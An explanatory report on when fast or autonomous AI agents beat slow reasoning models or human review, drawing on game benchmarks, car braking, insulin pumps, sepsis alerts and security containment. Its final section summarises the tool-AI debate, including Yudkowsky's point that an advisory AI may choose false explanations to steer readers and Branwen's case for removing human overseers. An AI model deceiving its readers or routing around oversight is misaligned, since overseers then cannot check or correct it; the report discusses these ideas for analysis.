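The experiment tested two models on the same tasks under four clocks. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model that reasons at length, takes about 19 seconds per response. Jev takes about half a second because it is a *decision model*, which gives a probability for each option on a list and writes no text. The paused clock stops the game during each response, the live clock lets it run, and the other two run it faster.

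| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol, average score | Jev, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice as fast | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol won five of the six game types with the games paused but lost all six with them running, scoring 1.51 on average against Jev's 13.51. It lost because it responded too slowly. In Snake, its median response took 14 seconds, during which the snake would move 21 squares. Speeding up the clock made little further difference to GPT-6.1-sol because its scores were already too low to fall much.

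Speed alone was not enough for a top score either. The fastest of the 13 models answered in a quarter of a second on average and scored 7.42. The highest-scoring model, StartLux 27B, took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.62.

The same effect appears outside arcade games. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar, a taxi service and other apps. In one task, the agent asks some colleagues who will order the cab, and must order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better on most kinds of task when it reasoned for longer, but worse on those with deadlines. As its reasoning effort rose from minimal to low to high, its success rate at carrying out long sequences of actions rose from 32% to 53% to 69%, while its success rate on the timed tasks fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to zero.

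Froger and colleagues then reran the timed tasks without counting the time the model took to generate its answers. The success rate of GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, overtaking that of Claude 4 Sonnet, a quicker model from Anthropic, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Delay alone therefore caused about a third of GPT-5's attempts to fail, and the model would have failed the other two thirds anyway. These models date from 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but Pan and colleagues found the same reversal with much newer models.

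### Smaller and faster models

The simplest remedy is to use a faster model, usually a smaller one, and accept somewhat worse decisions. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, using models of several sizes from the Qwen2.5 family in a share-trading simulation and the fighting game Street Fighter. They measured size in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

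In a simulated day of trading, a model with 14 billion parameters answered in 801 milliseconds and gained 23%, while a model half that size answered in 394 milliseconds and lost 13%. Kang and colleagues also made the larger model faster by storing some of its parameters less precisely. Its gain rose to 27% at 713 milliseconds but fell to 13% at 623, and when they reduced precision further, the model stopped working. In Street Fighter, the best model had 3 billion parameters and answered in 195 milliseconds. A smaller one answered in 142 milliseconds but fought worse, and its extra speed didn't help because the game accepts only about five actions a second.

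The best model size therefore depends on the task. The trading result is weak evidence about real markets because it covers two stocks on one day, and Kang and colleagues chose the rule that gives slower traders worse prices in the simulation. It does show that a fast model's decisions can be too poor for it to benefit from its speed.

*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on about 92,000 questions, such as whether a message is a phishing attempt or whether a patch fixes a software fault. On the questions that didn't concern an agent's next step, Jev, a fast model, was right 72.6% of the time and took 0.32 seconds. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before it answers, was right 81.1% of the time, took 2.3 seconds and cost about 200 times as much. For many simple judgements, the faster model may well be good enough.

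Chains of decisions are harder than single ones. Jev and two other models, Decision-2.0-Vega-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, were each 67.8% accurate on single steps taken from agents' work. On whole tasks, Jev succeeded 17.4% of the time, Vega 26.5% and Qwen 5.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate because a wrong step changes everything that follows. Anyone replacing a slow agent with a fast one should therefore test the fast one on whole tasks.

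Most of System1-Arena's multi-step tasks pause while the model decides, but it also has a live mode for some of its games and for driving and drone flight. In live mode, the world advances by the model's median response time at every step. This makes the test repeatable but leaves out the slow responses, which may do the most damage.

### Plans prepared in advance

An agent can also decide on several actions at once and carry them out while it thinks about the next ones. This may explain why Bird was the only game in which Jev did no worse live than paused, scoring 7.07 live and 6.93 paused. In Bird, the model chooses a schedule of flaps, which continues until its next answer. Pan and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not test it separately.

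A plan can go out of date while the model is still reasoning. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three games that advance after the model has written a certain number of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. Their planning agent used DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length, to write sequences of moves. It scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per move and 0.05 when it had 4,000. In one game of Snake, the snake moved on while R1 was reasoning, and the agent followed its old plan into a wall.

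Wen and colleagues also tested the quicker DeepSeek V3 as an agent that answered on every move. It always answered in time, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones because it didn't look far enough ahead. When they interrupted R1 at the time limit, it scored 0.01, against 0.39 for V3, because R1 usually hadn't reached a decision yet.

### A fast actor with a slow planner

Wen and colleagues' design, AgileThinker, runs a slow model and a fast model at the same time. The slow model keeps planning across several moves. Near the end of each move, the fast model reads the latest game state and the slow model's unfinished reasoning, then chooses an action. The slow model may be working from an outdated position, but much of its reasoning, such as which food leads into a trap, is still useful.

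AgileThinker scored 0.50 on the hard games, where the fast model alone scored 0.15, and 0.58 under the greatest time pressure, where the planner alone scored 0.05. Wen and colleagues then repeated the comparison in real time, with six minutes per move:

| Game | Fast model alone | Slow model alone | Both (AgileThinker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (crossing a busy road) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
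| Overcooked (cooking with a partner) | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Six minutes is closer to the timescale of an outage than to that of an arcade game. Even on that timescale, a model can be too slow if it reasons for long enough.

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) doubt that two models are necessary. They object that such designs fix the balance between thinking and acting in advance, whereas a good agent should think longer only when it has time. They instead trained a single model in games that kept running while it reasoned, starting with a slow clock and gradually speeding it up. The model received new observations as it reasoned, so it could change its planned move. In Snake, with 200 tokens between moves, adding these observations raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94 on the kinds of task used in training. The observations helped much less when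 the model had less time per move.

Schneider and colleagues also distinguished two ways of failing in Frogger, a game about crossing a road. An agent fails by inaction if a car hits it while it is thinking, and by action if it steps in front of a car. These were the results on an unfamiliar task, with only 50 tokens between moves:

| Model | Failed by inaction | Failed by action | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
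| Trained with the game paused | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with a fixed limit on thinking | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| Trained with the clock gradually speeding up | 19% | 12% | 69% |

An organisation could sort its own failures the same way. Many failures by inaction suggest that its agent or reviewers are too slow, and many failures by action suggest that someone should think or check for longer.

AgileThinker did badly in these tests, earning an average of 18% of the possible reward on unfamiliar tasks. This doesn't refute Wen and colleagues, who used much larger models and allowed at least 4,000 tokens per move, while Schneider and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters and allowed at most 400. A slow planner may be useful only if it has time to produce something worth reading. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that training under a clock also has a drawback, since it requires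 an environment that can be slowed down at first.

Pan and colleagues took the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, out of live play. Between games, it studied Jev's failures, tried other moves from saved positions with the game paused or slowed, and wrote instructions for Jev. One instruction for Mario was to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev tried a draft of the instructions in live play, and GPT-6.1-sol then revised them. Pan and colleagues adopted new instructions only if Jev scored higher with them on a separate set of tasks.

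After two rounds, Jev's average score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six game types. The process cost about $24 in fees. Practice seems to have been essential, since instructions based on Jev's failures alone left the score at 13.08. The instructions also helped other models, but not in every game. StartLux 27B improved on average, but its Tetris score fell from 33 to 24. Jev still scored far below the 43.9 that GPT-6.1-sol achieved when the games paused for it to respond, so the written instructions gave Jev only part of the slow model's ability.

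### Turning skills into programs

If the slow model can write instructions in advance, it can also write a program that runs without a model. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had language models write and repeatedly revise programs for 27 standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. The best set of programs, written by Claude Opus 5, scored 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best conventional method, which trains a small neural network by trial and error, scored 0.656. Two decision models that had not been trained on the tasks scored 0.239 and 0.192. Writing the programs took 23 hours, but they then completed all the tests in 96 seconds on an ordinary processor. The faster decision model took over nine hours on a graphics card.

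Zheng and colleagues argue that speed and quality need not conflict. They model an agent's performance in a changing environment as its capability minus the loss caused by its delay. A less capable agent then does better if its smaller loss from delay outweighs its lower capability. On RealtimeBench, for example, GPT-6.1-sol was 15.5 points ahead of Jev with the games paused. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol lost 42.3 points and Jev lost 14.8, so Jev finished 12 points ahead.

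This equation is true by definition. It shows that a fast program can beat a slow model, but not that the program will be as capable. The experiments are better evidence, though they have gaps. Standard control tasks wait for each action, so speed had no effect on the scores. Zheng and colleagues also didn't test the language models acting directly in the tasks for comparison. Their decision models may also have been weak examples of the type. One of them, Laya, answered 44.5% of the non-agent questions in System1-Arena correctly, compared with 72.6% for Jev.

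Wen and colleagues had less success with programs. Code written by DeepSeek R1 helped in Freeway, where a simple procedure works, but did worse than choosing moves directly in Snake and Overcooked. In Overcooked, a player has to guess what the partner is about to do, which is hard to express as rules. R1 had to write its code while the game was running, whereas Zheng and colleagues gave their models hours to test and revise, so the difference in results is partly due to preparation time.

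Preparing a response before a fault occurs moves the slow thinking to a time when delay does little harm. For example, the shop could write a program that withdraws a release if failed payments jump within five minutes of launch and the bank reports no outage. It could act within seconds on the faults its programmers expected, but a model or a person would still have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while payments fail.

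### What games leave out

If the shop's agent needs approval, switching to a faster model would barely reduce the total cost of a faulty release, because thinking time is a small part of the delay. Taking 19 seconds to answer instead of half a second adds about $310 to the cost of each faulty release, while the 15-minute wait for approval adds $15,000.

If the agent acts alone, the $310 matters more. Nine alerts in ten are right, so the extra thinking costs about $280 per alert on average. The tenth leads to a wrong withdrawal that costs $3,000, or $300 per alert on average. The slower model would have to prevent more than nine in ten wrong withdrawals to be worth the wait. If the loss were $100 a minute instead of $1,000, preventing one in ten would be enough.

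This comparison assumes one model response per incident, but an agent investigating an outage may call its model many times. Three 19-second responses would take up nearly the whole minute available under the shop's figures. Searching logs and restarting software also take time, which a faster model would not reduce.

In the games, the agent gets a complete and current description of the world and a list of everything it may do. In a real service, data can be late or missing, and working out the options may be most of the job. Errors in the games also have few lasting consequences. A collision ends only the current game, so the best strategy may be bolder than anyone would want in a payment system. No one has to approve the agent's actions, so the experiments don't measure the delay that people add.

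Gaia2 is closer to office work, but its colleagues and taxis are simulated. Its results also depend on how the model is connected to the apps. Some timed tasks require several actions at nearly the same moment, which the tested agents could not do because they took one action at a time.

Practice between games may also be hard to reproduce. Pan and colleagues point out that their method needs saved situations to return to, which may not exist where actions are physical or irreversible. A shop can often practise on a copy of its software, but that copy won't include its customers.

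The shop can still test the agent by replaying data from past incidents at their original speed and having the agent record what it would do and when. This would measure the agent's share of the delay under realistic conditions, including its slow cases. It would not show how the payment service would have responded to the agent's actions, because the recorded data reflect what the engineers did at the time.

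## Comparing results when systems advise and when they act

The games tested agents that needed nobody's permission, so they can't show what difference it makes when a system detects a problem but a person has to act on it. Cars allow that comparison, because manufacturers have sold many models both with a system that only warns the driver of a likely collision and with one that also brakes, and researchers have compared their crash rates. Randomised trials of insulin pumps allow a similar comparison. Hospital alerts for sepsis only advise, but they show what happens when people respond to advice late or not at all.

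### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

*Forward-collision warning* beeps, flashes a light or shakes the seat when a car is about to hit the one in front. *Automatic emergency braking* applies the brakes if the driver still doesn't respond. Cars with automatic braking usually give the warning too, so they work roughly like level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a person has a limited time before the machine goes ahead. That time is very short, since a car at 45 miles an hour covers 66 feet every second, and a driver looking at a phone needs part of that time to look up.

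Jessica Cicchino works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) mostly compared cars whose buyers had paid for one of these systems with the same models whose buyers had not, using police reports from 22 states. *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking* (Cicchino, 2018) did the same for General Motors cars. A much larger analysis, *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022), came from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US road safety regulator pool their data. Teoh (2021), in *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems*, studied heavy trucks on motorways.

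The table shows how much less often vehicles with each system ran into the vehicle ahead than vehicles with neither.

| Source | Vehicles | Warning alone | With automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, 2017 | Cars of several makes | 27% | 50% |
| Cicchino, 2018 | General Motors cars | 17% | 43% |
| PARTS, 2022 | 93 passenger models | 16% | 49% |
| Teoh, 2021 | Heavy trucks | 44% | 41% |

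In cars, the warning alone achieved between a third and a little over half of the crash reduction that came with automatic braking. Cicchino cites a related study of General Motors cars that found a similar pattern in reversing. Parking sensors and a rear camera cut backing crashes by 42%, and adding automatic braking raised the reduction to 78%.

These comparisons have weaknesses. People who pay extra for safety equipment may drive differently from people who don't, and Cicchino could adjust only for known characteristics such as age and insurance risk. The warning and braking systems also sometimes differed in their ability to detect vehicles. The General Motors cars that only warned had a camera with a 60-metre range, and their system worked only above 25 miles an hour. Those that braked could detect a vehicle at about 110 metres, and their system worked even at very low speeds. Some of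 the gap between 17% and 43% may therefore be due to better sensors. The margins of error were also wide, ranging from 4% to 28% for warnings and from 25% to 57% for braking.

One of Cicchino's comparisons covers a system that brakes without warning the driver first. Volvos with this system, which worked at up to 19 miles an hour, ran into other vehicles 43% less often than similar luxury cars without it. This suggests that automatic braking accounts for much of the reduction in crashes, although Volvos may differ from other luxury cars in other ways.

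The trucks are an exception, since warnings helped them about as much as automatic braking did. Truck drivers are professionals and may respond to a warning faster than the average motorist, so automatic braking would add less, but Teoh's figures can't confirm this. When trucks with warnings alone had rear-end crashes, the warning had sounded in only 31% of them, so a faster reaction to the warning could not have helped in the other 69%.

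### How sure the braking figures are

For most of its studies, PARTS didn't know how far each car had travelled, so it used the number of times cars were struck from behind as a stand-in, assuming that this depends on how much a car is on the road and not on its own brakes. In PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), cars with automatic braking struck the vehicle ahead 115,248 times and were struck from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. Cars without it struck the vehicle ahead 467,649 times and were struck from behind 618,350 times, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio was therefore 58% lower for cars with automatic braking. After adjusting for differences between the drivers, roads and cars, PARTS estimated the reduction at 49%.

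The theory may be wrong. In Cicchino's 2017 study, vehicles with both warning and braking were hit from behind 20% more often, perhaps because they stopped more suddenly than the driver behind expected. If the same were true of the cars in the PARTS data, they would seem to have driven 20% further than they had, and the real reduction would be about 39%. A later check makes such a large error unlikely. According to *PARTS*, NHTSA's summary of the research, an analysis using each car's actual mileage found a reduction of 50%, against 48% by the usual method. Letting the car act could still cause some extra hits from behind, which would also harm other drivers.

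Automatic braking has improved, reducing crashes by 46% in cars of model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in those of 2021–2023. It also makes the remaining crashes less severe. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found a 55% reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries. These newer studies give no figure for warnings alone, because few recent cars have a warning without automatic braking.

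The PARTS data compare the two approaches for cars that drift out of their lane. Cars that only warned the driver went off the road 2% less often, which could be chance, while cars that also steered back did so 5% less often. The margins of error overlap (−1% to 5% and 3% to 8%), so the data don't establish that steering is better than warning. Both effects are small compared with the effect of braking. PARTS suspects that many drivers switch the lane systems off, and its data record only whether a car left the factory with the system.

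The most recent report, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looked for conditions in which automatic braking might need improvement. Among 495,253 rear-end crashes, cars with automatic braking made up an unusually large share when the driver was older, the road curved or the surface was wintry. PARTS warns that these are associations and don't measure how well the braking worked. On ice, part of the explanation may be that the system decides to brake as quickly as ever but the car takes longer to stop.

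### Insulin pumps that alert or adjust

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin damages the body over the years, and too much can make someone pass out within hours. Many people wear a sensor that measures their glucose every few minutes and a pump that delivers insulin. With a *sensor-augmented pump*, the wearer reads the sensor and decides how to change the dose. With a *closed-loop* system, software adjusts the dose based on the readings, though the wearer typically still tells the pump about meals.

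Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 and over to a closed-loop system or a comparison group. *New closed-loop insulin systems*, a review of the field, gives the results. The closed-loop group's glucose was in the target range 61% of the time before the trial and 71% during it, a gain of 2.4 hours a day. The comparison group stayed at 59%. The closed-loop group also spent less time with dangerously low glucose. This matters because a pump could raise the time in range just by giving more insulin, but that would also cause more lows.

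Random assignment makes this better evidence than the crash studies, since careful patients could not choose the better pump. But the participants knew which pump they had, and this may have changed how they ate or how closely they watched their glucose. Six months is also too short to show whether closed-loop users have fewer of the eye, kidney and nerve problems that diabetes causes over decades.

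Later trials had similar results. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, 36 adults used both systems at home, for 12 days each. The typical time in range was 61% with the sensor-augmented pump and 69% with the closed loop. Time with low glucose fell from 3.5% to 1.6%, or from about 50 minutes a day to 23. For safety, the researchers had made their software less aggressive than an earlier version, and it still did better than the patients. But it ran only 90% of the time, so people had to be able to take over.

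Some pumps can take only one action on their own, which is to stop delivering insulin when glucose is about to fall too low. *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes*, another review, reports a pooled analysis of 17 short trials of closed-loop systems that deliver a second hormone as well as insulin. These systems increased time in range by 16.1 percentage points compared with ordinary pumps, but by only 6.9 compared with pumps that could stop insulin automatically. That one simple action might provide a good part of the benefit, but the trials differed a lot, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

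Quick reactions probably matter less in insulin dosing than in driving. Injected insulin takes an hour or so to have its full effect, so a delay of a few seconds makes no difference. The software's advantage is that it recalculates the dose every few minutes, day and night, whereas a sleeping person makes no adjustments unless an alarm wakes them.

### Sepsis alerts that wait for an answer

Treatment delays seem to matter in sepsis, at least for the sickest patients, and several hospitals use software that searches patients' records for early signs of it. The software alerts a doctor or nurse but doesn't give antibiotics itself, so any benefit depends on what that person does next.

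*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) examined one such system at five hospitals. The study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they were given antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

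The study can't prove that the quick response saved these patients, because nobody assigned the response times at random. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on medical AI, calls the study a "trial", which makes it sound stronger than it is. Suppose that some patients have clear symptoms and a 10% risk of death, while others have puzzling symptoms and a 20% risk, however fast anyone responds. Clinicians would confirm the clear cases sooner. If 80% of the quickly confirmed patients were clear cases, 12% of that group would die. If only half of the other patients were clear cases, 15% would die. The quick group's death rate would be 3 percentage points lower even though the faster response had saved no one.

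As in the New York study of sepsis treatment, adjustment can't remove all of this bias, and the faster wards may simply be better wards. The comparison group also combines patients whose alerts someone confirmed late with patients whose alerts nobody confirmed, so the study measures agreement with the alert as well as speed.

A randomized experiment avoids these problems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes one from Thailand that randomly assigned groups of emergency patients to care with or without an alert. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without it. The alert made treatment faster, but about a third of sepsis patients still waited more than an hour even with it. This result doesn't show whether the earlier antibiotics saved lives,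 and the Dutch ambulance trial is a reason to be cautious about assuming they did.

Elsewhere, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023 from a widely used sepsis model made by Epic, a medical records company. The commentary attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as well as the model. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when it was limited to data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill came from data showing that a doctor already suspected sepsis. An alert that tells doctors what they already suspect saves no time, and letting the software treat patients would not fix that.

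### What people lose when they rely on a machine

The studies of brakes and pumps measure the results of the whole system and don't show what happens to the person who used to do the job. Laboratory experiments can show this because researchers can make the automation fail on purpose.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined the results of 18 such experiments. They ranked automation by how much of the work it does and how far it extends through the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues described. People with more automation performed better and had less to do when the automation worked. When it failed, they performed worse than people with less automation and understood the situation less well.

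The losses were most likely once automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. An advisory system crosses this boundary when it recommends what to do about a problem instead of only describing it. If the shop's agent proposes withdrawing a particular release, it has crossed the boundary, even if an engineer types every command.

An experiment on in-flight icing shows how this can go wrong. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, but the two call for nearly opposite responses, and pilots have little time to tell them apart. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated landing approaches each. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a display showing the recommended response.

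Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, both groups did worse than the pilots with no aid. The harm was greatest with the display that gave instructions and in unfamiliar kinds of icing. The pilots were flying throughout and could have ignored the advice, so having a person make the final choice doesn't make wrong advice harmless. Nine pilots per group is too few to measure the size of the harm precisely, and results from a simulator may not carry over fully to real flight, but the direction of the effect fits with the larger body of experiments.

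Sarter and Schroeder recommend displays that describe the situation unless the aid is perfectly reliable. For the shop, this would mean a message such as "payments began failing two minutes after the release, and the bank reports no outage" instead of "withdraw the release". An engineer who gets the first message has to think about the cause and may be more likely to spot a mistake. That thinking takes time, though, so the engineer may respond more slowly when the aid is right.

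### When people and AI together do worse

Another reason to add a reviewer is that a person and an AI together might do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, an analysis of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

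When people alone did better than the AI alone, adding the AI tended to help. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding people tended to hurt. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, presumably because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. The losses appeared in tasks that involved making a decision. Results for tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, were more favourable, but there were few of them.

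The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so the AI systems in them are far behind current ones. The main pattern may still hold, and if it does, better models will make the second situation more common. Average accuracy also doesn't fully measure a reviewer's worth, because a reviewer who makes more small mistakes but stops one disaster could easily be worth having.

The shop's figures assume an unusually good reviewer. The agent alone is right in 90% of cases. The engineers catch 80% of its wrong proposals and never reject a right one, which raises accuracy to 98%. If they rejected one right proposal in eleven, the combination would be no more accurate than the agent alone. It would also cost the shop more than the agent alone, because a wrong withdrawal costs $3,000 while a faulty release costs $1,000 for every minute it stays live. Anyone who measures a catch rate should therefore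 also count the right proposals that reviewers reject.

### The dispute over automatic network defence

Automatic containment is the network security equivalent of automatic braking. When software detects signs of an intrusion, it disconnects the affected computer from the network and locks the accounts used on it. The alternative is to alert a security operations centre, a team of analysts who decide what to do.

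The main argument for automatic containment is that intruders can spread within minutes. The usual figures for this come from security vendors, such as CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes, but older evidence doesn't depend on them. SQL Slammer, a self-spreading program released in 2003, at first doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds, and it reached nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. At that initial rate, a one-minute delay means about 130 times as many infected computers, so no analyst could have approved a response in time.

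Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry attack in 2017, uses the same history to argue against AI defences. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Hutchins (2026) objects to vendors who say that AI has made attackers so fast that only AI can stop them. Attacks have been automatic since at least 1988, and ordinary code is much faster than a language model. Hutchins estimates that a language model would need between 20 seconds and 4.5 minutes just to process attack data the length of his article.

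Hutchins also thinks the vendors are speeding up the wrong stage. After the analysts raise an alarm, other departments often have to discuss it before anyone removes the intruder, which can take days. If removal takes 30 minutes and the average intruder needs 29, an AI that assesses alerts in a millisecond still won't stop that intruder in time. Hutchins would rather keep the intruder from getting anywhere by using protection that is already in place and so has no decision latency. For instance, Windows can keep passwords in a protected area that an intruder can't read, and companies can give each computer a different administrator password so that stealing one doesn't open the rest.

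Despite the title, Hutchins favours automatic action. For alerts that are rarely false, such as those for software that copies stored passwords, he wants companies to isolate the computer and lock the accounts immediately, because one possible error is much worse than the other. A company can reconnect a computer, he writes, but "you can't un-ransom a network". He objects to using a slow and sometimes inaccurate language model for this, since most existing security products can do it with a simple rule.

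*Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, agrees with these recommendations but disputes Hutchins's claim that few attackers use AI. It points out that Hutchins accepts CrowdStrike's 29-minute figure but rejects the same report's figure for the growth of AI-assisted attacks. It also cites published logs that show an amateur using commercial AI models to break into at least fourteen companies.

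Hutchins's own evidence on what AI attackers can do is limited as well. He cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over a simulated company network in only three of ten attempts, although the network had no active defences. The test covered one model on one network and didn't measure speed, and Anthropic has released newer models since. flyingpenguin has the stronger argument on this point, but this makes little difference to the case for containment, which was already good against attacks that used no AI.

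No public study seems to have made a comparison like Cicchino's for network defence. Such a study would divide the same set of alerts between analysts and automatic containment, then count both the successful attacks and the computers isolated by mistake. Mistaken isolations matter because containment can be disruptive. Isolating one employee's laptop wastes a few minutes, but isolating the shop's payment server would stop its sales. Hutchins acknowledges that companies often hesitate to lock accounts because other systems depend on them. An attacker could also trigger containment deliberately.

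### What the successful systems have in common

The evidence for letting systems act is best for automatic brakes and closed-loop pumps, which share three features with the containment that Hutchins recommends. The system can take only one narrow kind of action, so engineers can test it thoroughly and limit the damage it can do. It responds to a clear signal, such as a vehicle close ahead or a glucose reading. It also has to act sooner than a person reliably would. Sepsis alerts fit the third feature better than the first two, because treatment is urgent but the signs are ambiguous and the right treatment varies.

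These three features may be necessary, but they don't guarantee a large benefit. Automatic steering has all three on a well-marked road, yet it prevented only about 5% of the crashes it was meant to prevent. Acting also adds little if the person would have responded in time anyway, as the truck results illustrate.

Withdrawing a release is a narrow action, and at $1,000 a minute the shop has good reason to hurry. The weak point is the signal, because a bank outage can look like a faulty release and one alert in ten is wrong for that reason. The shop might therefore gain more from an automatic check on the bank than from a better model. The action stays narrow only if the agent can do nothing except restore the previous version. If the shop also let it rewrite the payment code, the results for brakes and insulin pumps would be little help in predicting how well it would do.

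## Deciding whether to build a system that acts at all

Automatic brakes and insulin pumps are narrow systems. Since at least 2012, people who study the risks of advanced AI have argued about whether a highly capable AI should act in the world or only give advice. Most of them had in mind systems smarter than any person, so not everything they wrote applies to an agent that watches a payment service. But the debate helps separate several reasons for letting a system act, only some of which involve delay.

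### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building "tools" instead of "agents" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a research group that worked on AI risk. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. A *tool AI* (an advisory system) then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an *agent AI* (an acting system) carries it out. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

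Karnofsky thought a tool could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, because it would have no goal that a misleading answer could serve and people could inspect its reasoning before doing anything. He also expected most advanced AI to take this form, because programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all software and leave out the execution. He answered the objection that even a tool must act to collect data by saying that it could recommend what to collect, and that people could gradually stop reviewing those recommendations once they had proved reliable.

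Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that people often can't check the advice. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Asking for explanations that people can understand creates another problem, because the system must then choose explanations by their effect on the reader. If its programmers score explanations by how well the reader's next action turns out, a false explanation may score higher than a true one.

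Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally advises rather than acts. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without asking the user first. People notice the few programs that consult them and overlook the rest. This doesn't show which design is safer, but it does suggest that programmers leave people out when their answer isn't worth the trouble of asking.

Karnofsky's reasoning also awkwardly implies that if displaying and executing are interchangeable last steps, anyone can turn a tool into an agent by replacing the display step with execution. An engineer at the shop might do this in an afternoon.

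### People as the slow step

The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, argues that AI systems that act will outcompete those that only advise. Its first argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process can't save more time than that step takes. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's delay, so speeding up the program can never make trading more than twice as fast.

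At the shop, where the engineer accounts for 15 of the 16 minutes, removing the engineer would make withdrawals 16 times as fast.

Branwen adds that the gain from removing the person grows as the AI improves. Whether it does depends on how the observation loses value. With a faulty release, removing the 15-minute wait saves $15,000 whether the agent takes 1 minute or 45. The gain does grow for a traffic reading with a half-life of 3.5 minutes. If the agent takes 45 minutes, the reading is worthless with or without the wait. If the agent takes 1 minute, removing the wait raises the reading's remaining value from 4% to 82%.

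This argument depends only on latency, so it is weak when other steps are slower than the person. One of Branwen's examples of a tool AI picks out promising drugs for doctors to test. If the trial takes five years, a week spent reading the AI's list adds about 0.4% to the time. The argument also supports automation in general, since a fixed rule removes the person as well as an agent does.

Branwen also claims that people eventually make the results worse, even when speed doesn't matter. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, the people at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked from the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, decided many games. This fits the experiments on human-AI teams, where adding people tended to worsen results when the AI alone did better than people alone. Branwen's other example, that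 human error may cause most airline accidents, is weaker because accident statistics leave out the accidents that pilots prevented.

### Choosing what to observe and learn from

Branwen's second argument is that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An AI that can choose what to observe, how long to compute and which examples to learn from should do better than one that can't. For instance, a robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so recordings of random movements teach a system very little about gripping. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves. It rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the human games never reached.

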